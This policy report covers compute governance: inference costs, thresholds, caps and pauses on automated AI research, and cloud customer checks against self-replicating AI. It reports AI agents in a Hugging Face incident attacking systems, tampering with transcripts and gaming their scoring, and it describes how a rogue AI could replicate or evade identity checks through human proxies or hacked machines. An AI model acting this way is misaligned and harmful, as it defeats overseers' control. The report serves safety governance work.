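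Distillation, better chips and better software are among the reasons the price of a given capability falls quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the price of input tokens fell 600-fold between GPT-3 in June 2020 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025, or about fourfold a year. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) starts from the same GPT-3 price but ends with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, and finds a fall of only about twofold a year. The later models are far better than GPT-3, so neither comparison measures the price of a fixed capability.

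The price of a fixed level of capability falls faster. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* estimates that capabilities only the most expensive models had 2 to 12 months ago are now available at about 20% of those models' price per token. This somewhat overstates the drop, because GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on 14 of 23 tests than GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's top model eleven weeks earlier.

Prices per token can also be misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. Epoch AI uses cases like this to estimate, very roughly, that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year.

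Other estimates of how the cost per task changes vary widely. Ruiloba Portilla found that the cost of running a whole collection of tests fell by a median of 73-fold a year. The weighted average was 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one score level that o1's very high cost had distorted. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which adjusts for quality, doesn't establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell between April 2025 and July 2026. This is weak evidence against a fall, because the study measured token use in July and August 2026 and applied the results to earlier months. Its prices per task also cover only 14 of the 87 models that offered the best value.

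Epoch AI's range for how fast inference costs fall seems the most reasonable basis for planning, though the true rate could be well outside it. At the rates in that range, falling costs would offset a 14-fold increase in the cost of inference in 14 to 20 months.

### Can the threshold be repaired?

Counting post-training compute answers much of Ord's second argument, provided the count includes the inference that produced the training data. Suppose the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of solutions, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Generating the solutions takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP and training on them takes 6 × 10²². This round would exceed the MIRI agreement's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP only if the inference counted. Ord says the EU AI Act counts both. A developer who obtained the solutions from another company's model might still declare only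 the training compute, unless the law also requires whoever trains on bought or copied data to count the compute used to generate it.

This doesn't address inference after training, so Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models with post-training that lets them benefit from a lot of inference. The general threshold might be 10²⁶ FLOP and the lower one 10²⁴. Villalobos and Atkinson thought inference could make up for about that hundredfold difference in training compute on reasoning tasks. The idea made more sense when few models could reason at length. Now that all the leading developers offer such models, the lower threshold would in practice become the general one and cover many more harmless models. Somebody could also add the reasoning training to an open-weight model after its release, so any duties tied to the lower threshold would have to fall on whoever does the post-training.

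A threshold on inference seems the weakest of the three repairs. None of the threshold regimes reviewed in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) attaches a duty to inference. As Ord points out, such a threshold would regulate how people use a model, so the same model could be legal for a short answer and illegal for a long one. A user could split work between accounts or providers to stay under the threshold, and the hacking example above shows how little compute one dangerous task may need. Inference totals may still be useful for the separate problem of measuring how much work AI does in the economy.

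Heim and Koessler's approach, a training threshold followed by tests, still seems better, as long as the threshold is fairly low and the tests use a lot of inference compute. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already tells developers to take inference compute into account. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve that shows how performance rises with inference compute, since a single score may come from a test that used little of it. A large developer can afford such tests. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 10 million tokens per attempt, take at most 5 billion tokens, which would cost between $25,000 and $150,000 at GPT-5.5's prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens.

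A regulator could also use the curve to anticipate what performance attackers will be able to afford. If the cost of a fixed capability keeps falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the same performance will cost 25 to 100 times less in two years. Before allowing a developer to publish a model's weights, the regulator could therefore test the model with 25 to 100 times the budget that a likely attacker could afford today.

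## Limits on the compute that AI companies use to automate their own research

A training threshold does little to restrain a company that improves its algorithms with models it already has. A government could instead limit how much compute the company devotes to automated research, or keep the power to pause that research. How well this would work against a software intelligence explosion depends on what AI research needs most, which economists have not settled.

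### How companies use compute for research

AI appears to be quickly taking over research work at Anthropic. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Both figures come from Anthropic itself. Its *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. AI still has clear gaps in ability, though. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

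Automated research needs compute to run the AI researchers (inference) and to run their experiments, which mostly involve training models to test ideas.

Chan and colleagues' estimate of at least millions of AI researchers comes from the number of tokens a company can generate. OpenAI has enough inference compute for about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours, a person's working day:

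10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

The true number could be ten times lower or higher. Even so, a cap on AI labour would have to be extremely tight. A company limited to using 1% of this capacity for research would still have the equivalent of 20,000 to 2 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands.

Experiments have so far used most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that they used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. In July 2026, however, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not publish the share itself.

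### Returns to research

More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because the easy improvements run out. Chan and colleagues model this with A for the quality of the software and E for the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra labour adds to progress, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so progress speeds up if λ is larger than β. Economists express this as the returns to research effort:

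r = λ / β

If r is above 1, each improvement arrives faster than the last. If r is 1, the pace stays constant, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values at which an explosion would fizzle out.

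The forecast of a tenfold speed-up within about 1.5 years uses the averages of the central estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the ninth is complete after about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If λ were 0.8 and β were 1, each doubling would take 15% longer than the one before.

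Several biases affect the estimates of r. The estimates measure labour by the number of authors on published papers, and they mostly omit improvements made after pre-training, which could make r too low. The data also come from years in which compute grew rapidly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger training runs. This last bias matters most for a cap. If the government held compute down, r would probably be lower than the historical data suggest, and the cap would slow progress more than the model implies.

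### Whether the loop is already strong enough

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists, asks whether AI could now accelerate its own progress without more people or chips. The answer is probably not yet. The authors measure capability with an index from Epoch AI, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

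r × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 index points when its training compute, or the efficiency of its algorithms, rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). The paper sets r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew about threefold a year. Each index point would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them four times as productive. If the older model had given them no help, their productivity grew by 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A gain of 15% per point would have required a ninefold increase in productivity.

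The result is sensitive to r. At 1.9, the top of the range that Chan and colleagues use, the required gain falls to 8%, and the engineers' figure would already exceed it. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4% per point. The loop is therefore probably still too weak to sustain itself, although Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising.

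Any acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of developing a model, and AI makes one of them ten times cheaper. The total cost falls by only 45%, and further progress on the same process can save at most another 5% of the original cost. Cunningham and colleagues expect such temporary accelerations because AI helps most where a computer can quickly check the result.

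### Should a cap limit AI labour or experiments?

A government might cap the number of AI researchers, the compute for their experiments, or both. The best choice depends on how easily one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics, which with equal weights is:

research output = (½ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

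K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is above 1, extra researchers can largely make up for missing compute, for instance by designing better experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits research progress. If σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

Suppose a company starts with one unit of each input, so its output is 1 for any value of σ. Automation then raises its labour to 100 units, but its experiment compute stays at 1.

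| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research output after automation | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Loss from halving experiment compute | 50% | 29% | 5% |
| Loss from halving AI labour | 1% | 29% | 46% |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output could not exceed 2 even with unlimited labour, so a cap on AI researchers would be nearly useless, while a cap on experiments would be powerful. With an elasticity of 2, the reverse would be true.

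The elasticity also affects whether an explosion can happen. In Whitfill and Wu's model, an r above 1 is enough for an explosion if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, research output hits a ceiling, and an explosion requires that improvements make further improvements so much easier that human researchers alone would have set one off. Whitfill and Wu find this condition fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, comes from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It is based on how each company's compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute. If that relative price doubles, a company with an elasticity of 2 should use four times as much compute per employee, and one with an elasticity of 0.5 only 1.4 times as much. The estimate was 2.58, which means that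 labour and compute can easily substitute for each other.

The second version counts experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. As training runs grow, each such experiment needs more compute. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

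The two results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies bought far more compute per employee. This looks like substituting compute for labor given the falling price of compute, but like dependence on experiments given that companies kept paying for them as each one became more expensive.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The 90% figure for OpenAI's experiments in the same year implies nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but a change in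 the ratio over the decade would. The first estimate is also weak because, if it were correct, adding training compute to the calculation should not have changed the result.

Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help only at large scale, which gives some support to the second version. But Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it.

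A cap on total research compute avoids part of the dispute, because halving both inputs in the formula halves output whatever the elasticity is. But such a cap restricts more than necessary if only one input matters. A cap on labour alone would also wear off quickly. If models became twice as efficient to run every 4.5 months, a company would make up for a halving of its inference compute in that time. A cap on experiments may last longer, because better algorithms improve the efficiency of experiments and frontier runs by the same proportion.

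### Capping research compute

A cap could be a share of the company's compute or a fixed amount. A share is easier to apply to companies of different sizes, but it allows more research computing as they grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that grew at this rate under a 20% cap could do 3.3 times as much research computing after one year and 11 times as much after two. A fixed cap, measured in H100-equivalents, would not rise as the company grew.

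Inspectors would need the company's job records to check compliance, because they cannot distinguish an AI agent's research from customer service by classifying workloads from outside. These records list who started each job, on how many chips and for what purpose. Auditors could open a random sample of jobs and compare their contents with their labels. This should expose large-scale mislabelling, but many jobs would be hard to classify. For example, an agent that speeds up the software behind a chatbot improves a product and may also reduce the compute needed for the next round of research.

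Companies would have strong reasons to resist the limit. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Ten mentioned the choice between using scarce compute for research and selling it to customers, and one guessed that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries. A limit would lead companies to sell some of this compute to customers instead, so adoption might speed up as research slows.

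### Approval before internal deployment

A government could also require approval before a company uses a new model for its own research. Many researchers expect such internal use to become more important. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view on the question, half told Field and colleagues that companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. Those who expected secrecy thought companies would want to preserve their lead, save compute and prevent distillation. Others thought investors' demand for revenue would force a release. The sample may not be typical, since 182 researchers were invited to take part.

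Much of this activity falls outside current law. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, criticise the unclear boundary between "research", which is exempt, and "deployment", which is regulated. A company can run a model every day to write its training code and still call this research. Kwon and Casper add that rules sometimes target the right dangers but miss where they arise. For example, AIREA, a US bill, would have evaluators look for "scheming behavior" and loss-of-control scenarios, but it only partly covers internal use. Companies' internal decisions also determine which products will exist later, and when.

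A workable rule would need to state clearly when a company must get approval. It could require approval when a model gets permission to change training code, start experiments or direct other agents without a person approving each action, and again when the company greatly increases the number of copies of that model. Requiring approval for every new version would be impractical because developers produce many intermediate versions. An inspector could check compliance by comparing the list of approved models with the access settings on the company's systems. OpenAI already conducts its own safety reviews at about the same stage, but the company decides the outcome.

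Chan and colleagues suggest that accredited auditors or a government body test the model before the decision. Another option is to station outside inspectors at the company permanently, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. They would suit this work better than occasional visitors because a model's permissions can change within hours.

### Reporting how much research AI does

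Reporting duties restrict companies least. In Field and colleagues' interviews, almost all the researchers favoured measures based on transparency, while they were split over "red lines", meaning limits that should trigger a strong response. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators, including these seven:

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
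|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute | A shift from experiments to internal inference | Companies first have to classify their jobs |
| Compute as a share of research spending | AI replacing paid staff | Larger training runs also raise it |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Who really decides on training runs and releases | Staff may understate AI's role |
| Subversion incidents | AI sabotaging experiments or hiding misbehaviour | AI systems may escape detection |
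| Number of researchers | Loss of people able to check the work | It may rise until automation is nearly complete |
| Compute efficiency | A sudden acceleration | Several causes can produce the same jump |
| Permission lists | Actions AI may take without human review | They do not show how often AI takes them |

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that companies report the first four confidentially to governments, possibly combined into industry-wide totals. Auditors could check the spending figures against invoices and the compute figures against job records. The survey on decisions is harder to verify, so it would be more useful alongside other evidence. For example, growing AI involvement in major decisions is more worrying if people are also finding more defects in AI-written code.

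Nobody has established what value of any indicator should cause a government to act. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that Anthropic has published several measurements without saying what levels would lead to limits. Some indicators also arrive late. For example, defects that human reviewers missed can be recorded only after somebody finds them.

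Cunningham and colleagues' condition could serve as a trigger for closer scrutiny, since the loop might be able to sustain itself if research effort rose by more than about 15% per index point. The threshold is too uncertain for an automatic ban, but companies could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how they divide research spending between people, experiments and inference. Cunningham and colleagues also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective, but they would provide some evidence about σ and take little effort to collect. A stronger test would be to randomly assign teams different amounts of AI labour and experiment compute.

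### Power to pause research

Chan and colleagues also propose that governments, data centre operators and AI companies prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in an emergency. This would be one of the few measures fast enough to use during a sudden takeover.

OpenAI put its largest reinforcement-learning run on hold in August 2026, and Anthropic postponed pre-training in November. Both companies could identify a large run and delay it while still serving customers. But they chose the timing and scope themselves, and smaller research continued. The two cases are therefore good evidence that a government could halt a large run, but they do little to show that it could halt thousands of small experiments against a company's will.

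A complete shutdown would be the easiest to verify, because inspectors can see whether the chips have power, but it would cut off every customer. Verifying a pause limited to research would depend on the company's job records, with the same labelling problems as a cap. Those records would also need protection from the AI systems, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

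Barnett suggests two ways to monitor inference once models can automate AI research. A regulator could look for prohibited work, or allow chips to run only models it has approved. The second approach doesn't require the regulator to judge each job, but it would have to cover even small clusters that can run a dangerous model. For a domestic pause in the first days of an emergency, controlling the largest sites would probably matter more than covering small clusters, because most of the AI researchers and experiments would be at the largest sites.

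A pause delays more progress when research is moving faster. At ten times today's pace, five weeks would bring about as much progress as a year does now, so a five-week pause would give people time to examine a year's worth of changes. The pause would help less if the company had already copied its methods or models elsewhere, or if a rival continued. A government could also use the power to order pauses to slow every company except a favourite, so a court or another independent body would need to review each order.

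### The cost to safety research

A limit on automated research would also slow work on making AI safer, perhaps substantially. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. Automation may also give researchers more time and better tools to supervise AI.

Automation may still speed up capabilities research more than safety research. Progress in safety is harder to measure, particularly if a system hides its misbehaviour, while a program can quickly test whether new code runs faster. If so, slowing both kinds of research would still give safety researchers more time before the next generation of models. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could test for this imbalance by comparing productivity gains in their safety and pre-training teams.

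An exemption for safety research would preserve some of the benefit, but an unlimited one would become a loophole, because work such as training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers and to automated research. A fixed allowance with its own job records would be easier to police. If a company spends 5% of its research compute on safety and a cap halves the total, letting safety keep its full amount would leave other research with 45% of the original total instead of 47.5%. Protecting existing safety work would therefore take little compute from other research, and auditors could concentrate on requests to enlarge the allowance.

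## Customer checks at cloud providers and data centres against self-replicating AI

A pause on automated research works only while the AI is running on its developer's machines. An AI that had copied itself onto other computers without permission could keep running there after the developer shut down the original. METR calls this threat rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire their own resources, multiply and evade attempts to stop them. Such an AI would still need chips, and many suitable chips belong to companies that rent them out. These companies could check their customers, as banks do, and cut off those that break the rules.

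### What an AI needs to survive on its own

A self-replicating AI needs its weights, hardware to run them, money or stolen access to get that hardware, and enough time to act before somebody finds it. Compute providers have some influence over all four.

| Need | What a compute provider can do | What it cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Protect the servers that hold them and limit how much data leaves | Models whose weights are already public |
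| Hardware | Refuse to rent out chips, or switch them off | Hacked machines, privately owned chips, other providers |
| Money or stolen access | Check who is paying and look for hijacked accounts | Where the money came from, and people who pay on the AI's behalf |
| Time | Keep records, investigate odd behaviour, respond quickly to alerts | Machines whose owners never look |

Limits on outgoing data can protect weights that are still secret. If no more than 10 gigabytes a day could leave the servers, copying out a terabyte of weights would take 100 days. An open-weight model could replicate without any theft, because its weights are already on many computers.

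Providers have the most control over hardware, and how much an AI needs depends mainly on the model's size. At 16 bits per parameter, 27 billion parameters take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran open-weight models of 27 to 35 billion parameters on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, and a model of 122 billion on two H100s. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, so one copy needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each, joined by fast connections, just to hold the weights.

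### What current models can do

RepliBench, a set of tests published by the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025, splits self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, setting them up on new hardware and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks.

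This measure is generous because it allows ten attempts. A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt has a 50% chance of at least one success in ten, by the formula for repeated attempts in an earlier section. An AI that sets off an alarm when it fails may not get ten attempts. RepliBench also tested the steps separately, and if four steps each succeed independently half the time, all four succeed together only 6% of the time.

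In December 2025, the institute reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025, though it thought a real-world attempt was still unlikely to succeed. In May 2026, Air and colleagues showed that some open-weight models could copy themselves between deliberately vulnerable test machines without human help.

These tests measure what a model can do when told to, which is different from what it would do unprompted. They are still relevant to customer checks because a person could also release a self-replicating AI on purpose. METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue agents once models are capable enough. It relied on estimates of what such agents might earn and how well they could hide, which nobody has been able to test in practice.

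### From identity to suspension

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) is the main proposal for using compute providers as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. Providers would secure the models they host, keep records, verify customers' claims, and enforce rules by restricting access. Airlines already play a similar role when they check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, as do banks when they look for illicit payments.

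The most detailed official design for customer checks is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, a rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in January 2024. It covers "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computers on which customers can run software of their choice. Suppose an unknown foreign company wants to rent 32 H100s for three months.

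Under the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, the provider would first have to collect the company's name, address, email, phone number and place of registration, and the locations from which it will use the chips. The provider would also have to identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who own at least 25% of the company or exercise substantial control over it. It would then check documents or other evidence until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they all were.

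The provider then records the card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet the customer pays with. While the account is open, the provider also logs the internet addresses from which the customer manages the chips. These logs could later show that somebody else has taken over the account.

Providers check customers more closely when their orders are larger. Heim and colleagues would reserve close scrutiny, including workload classification, for customers whose workloads cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. An order for 32 H100s would attract little attention. At the speed assumed earlier, these chips perform about 10²³ FLOP in three months, a thousandth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110.

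The proposed rule would require a provider to tell the Commerce Department when a transaction could allow a foreign customer to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. An AI that has copied itself to new hardware is running a model rather than training one, so this requirement might never apply to it, however many chips it rented.

As a last step, a provider that cannot confirm a customer's identity may turn the customer away, or allow limited use under closer monitoring while it keeps trying. It needs a procedure for closing the account if the checks fail, and another for legitimate customers it rejected by mistake. It keeps the records for at least two years after the account is closed or last used. After an investigation, the Commerce Department could also order all American providers to cut off a particular foreign customer, or customers from a particular country.

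### What happened to the proposed rule

The rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which concerned foreign hackers, in January 2021. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the reports on AI training in 2023, and Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. A March 2025 copy of AGORA still lists the rule as proposed, and there is no sign that the Commerce Department put it into force.

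Industry mostly opposed the proposed customer checks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called them costly and burdensome and asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order. Other companies said they already had measures against misuse, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. The technology policy think tank ITIF argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the checks could divert resources from work that actually finds attackers.

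ITIF's best example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the US government links to the Chinese state. The group used valid accounts and went undetected for a long time. Checking customers when they open accounts would not have caught this, because the accounts belonged to genuine customers. Self-replicating AI could cause the same problem if it used stolen logins, so providers would need to monitor existing accounts for unusual use as well as check new customers.

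The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* objects to customer checks across AI services in general. It argues that regulators could not separate risky cyber work from routine work, and that they should first try higher penalties, better-funded enforcement and stronger security. Stronger security would help against a self-replicating AI, probably more than identity checks would. Higher penalties would not deter the AI itself, but they might deter people from helping it. Risky customers are indeed hard to tell from ordinary ones. American banks can follow a simple rule, which is to report every cash transaction above $10,000, but a small order for chips looks the same whether a start-up or a rogue AI places it.

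### Customers who act for an AI

RepliBench found that models in 2025 struggled to pass know-your-customer checks, even when they could handle the technical side of renting a server. Identity checks therefore seem to be an obstacle to an AI that acts alone, since it has no passport to show.

Customer checks are a much smaller obstacle to an AI that acts through people. Someone might open an account because the AI pays or deceives them, or because they want it to spread. The provider would then see a real person with genuine documents. A company could also have a human director who follows the AI's instructions in every decision. The proposed rule defines a beneficial owner as an individual and an individual as a natural person, so the provider would correctly enter the director's name without learning that the AI makes the decisions.

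The rule would do even less if the helper were American. Providers would collect basic information from all customers, but once they had taken reasonable care to establish that a customer was American, they would not have to verify that customer's identity any further. Heim and colleagues recommend extending checks to domestic customers, but only those using compute on the scale of frontier AI.

Customer checks still have some value when a human acts as an intermediary between the AI and the provider. Each helper might become suspicious, talk or leave a trail of payments. Once investigators identify one bad account, they can search for others that share its card, address or director. The records are therefore more useful after an incident than at the start, and Heim and colleagues list attributing incidents among the main purposes of keeping them.

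A provider could also ask customers what they need the compute for and check whether their usage matches. This might expose a supposed animation studio that runs a language model day and night, but it would reveal much less about a supposed AI start-up, since a real one would do the same.

### Machines with no customer to check

Customer checks don't stop an AI from using a computer it has broken into, because the legitimate owner has already passed any checks or bought the machine outright. The owner may not notice the intruder for months. Registers of chips don't help much, because hacking a chip doesn't move it from its registered location. Defence depends on the owner's security.

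Customer checks at cloud providers and data centres also miss models running on ordinary hardware. A model of 27 billion parameters loses some quality when stored at 4 bits per parameter instead of 16, but its weights then take up about 14 gigabytes and fit on a good gaming graphics card. Extending the checks to every buyer of such cards would be very intrusive and gain little, since many people already own one.

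The proposed US rule would have covered foreign resellers of American cloud services, but the Bureau of Industry and Security did not count American companies' foreign subsidiaries as US providers. Some commenters summarised by Akin Gump warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. A rogue AI would have at least as much reason to do so. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the narrower remote-access rule that the Commerce Department issued in November 2026 does cover data centres abroad, but it targets customers from China and certain other countries and applies only from about 750 H100s upwards.

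### What the Hugging Face incident showed

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best available evidence on how quickly people notice AI agents acting outside their limits. The agents were taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test would score them, and the attack was not an attempt at self-replication.

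The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. It took this long even though OpenAI had far better access to the agents than any cloud provider has to a customer's work.

Stopping the agents was simpler than finding them. They still depended on models OpenAI was running, so the company could cut them off without asking anyone else. If the agents had moved a model to rented or hacked machines during those nine days, OpenAI would have needed help from every company whose hardware the copies were using.

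Customer checks would have made no difference in July, because OpenAI is among the world's best-known buyers of compute and would pass any identity check. Heim and colleagues do want their rules to cover companies that use their own data centres, but this case needed someone who watched the agents and had the authority to stop them.

### Emergency shutdown

Providers can shut down a known account within minutes. Heim and colleagues give a "computer worm-like AI system" as an example of what a provider might disable. Finding the right accounts is harder. An order to stop every copy of a model is useful only if providers can recognise that model, and they normally cannot see which one a customer is running. Confidential computing, which protects customers' secrets from the provider, would make recognising the model even harder.

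A provider that cannot identify the AI has to choose between doing too little and switching off many innocent customers. Customer checks could make this choice easier. If verified customers with a known business used 95% of the chips, the provider could suspend the other 5% first and keep hospitals and banks running while it investigated. It could also disconnect the suspected machines from the internet before turning them off, which would stop them from spreading the AI and preserve evidence. This would require preparation, including a list of essential services, staff on duty at all hours, and a law specifying who may give the order and who pays if it was a mistake.

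*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains why coordination is difficult. An organisation that runs all the agents can stop them by itself, and organisations that share a platform can agree on common rules. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and control depends on shared infrastructure and collective action. An AI that spreads beyond its developer moves from the first situation, which is the easiest to control, to the third, which is the hardest.

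Finding most of the copies may not be enough, because any that remain could multiply again. If 20 copies exist and investigators have a 90% chance of finding each one, they have only a 12% chance of finding them all.

Eradication is not the only useful goal, though. Epidemiologists use the number R for how many new infections each case causes, and here it can stand for how many new copies each copy makes before someone removes it. The population shrinks if R is below 1. Suppose that R is 1.8, that 60% of new copies would run on rented chips, and that customer checks block 80% of those:

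R = 1.8 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.94

In this invented case, the checks stop the AI from growing even though they miss one rented copy in five and do nothing about hacked machines. They would achieve less if the AI moved to hardware where nobody checks after being refused. Faster detection also lowers R, because each copy has less time to make others, so a provider that halves the time to discovery might contribute as much as one that checks identities.

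If containment failed, the remaining options would be drastic. In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, examined three of them: shutting down the internet worldwide, destroying electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude nuclear explosions, and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue one. He found that none was likely to work reliably and that all carried serious risks. Other RAND researchers have urged governments and AI companies to agree in advance on what counts as a loss of control, who has to be told and how to contain it. Such planning takes little effort by comparison, and one of the first measures to plan would be how compute providers suspend accounts.

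### Large models and small ones

Customer checks are most useful when the AI is large. Running one copy of a one-terabyte model takes at least 13 closely connected data-centre chips, so few hacked machines would be suitable, and nearly every candidate site belongs to an identifiable company. An AI that uses more chips is also easier to notice. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s costs $17.5 million a year, and somebody has to account for that money. Customer checks could therefore limit how much a rogue AI can do even where they fail to remove it.

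Customer checks do little against a model small enough to run on two H100s. Two H100s cost about $35,000 a year at the same rate, which is an ordinary order for a company. The Commerce Department's trigger of about 750 H100s is 375 times as large. A limit low enough to cover two chips would affect a huge number of researchers and small firms, and the AI could still use a private computer.

Identity checks might reasonably begin at around 16 H100-equivalents in one connected cluster. One copy of the largest open-weight models needs roughly this much compute, and the MIRI agreement would start monitoring clusters at the same size. Splitting an order of this size between several providers would hide it, but the slow connections between sites would make a single copy run much more slowly.

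Such a limit would lose value as algorithms improve. Suppose the training compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, and half of this saving, on a logarithmic scale, comes from using smaller models. The model needed for that capability would then shrink by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year. At 8 bits per parameter, a terabyte holds about a trillion parameters. After about four years, a model with 27 billion parameters, which fits on a single chip, could do what a trillion-parameter model can do today. This would take 6.6 years if the compute requirement fell only threefold a year, and less than two years at the 60-fold rate from Scher's weighted average.

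## Total inference compute as a measure of work handed to AI

Cloud companies check their customers to catch an AI that runs without permission. In the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, somebody gives permission at every step, such as when a bank automates its credit decisions or a ministry automates its letters, and no single event reveals the danger. Each step takes compute, so if institutions hand over more of their work, the total compute they use to run AI should rise. A government that tracked this total might notice the change before it affected wages or elections.

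A total in FLOP means little by itself, so researchers convert it into hours of human work. The arithmetic is simple, but some of the inputs are very uncertain.

### From FLOP to working hours

The conversion is:

human-equivalent hours = inference FLOP × utilisation / (FLOP per token × tokens per human-equivalent hour)

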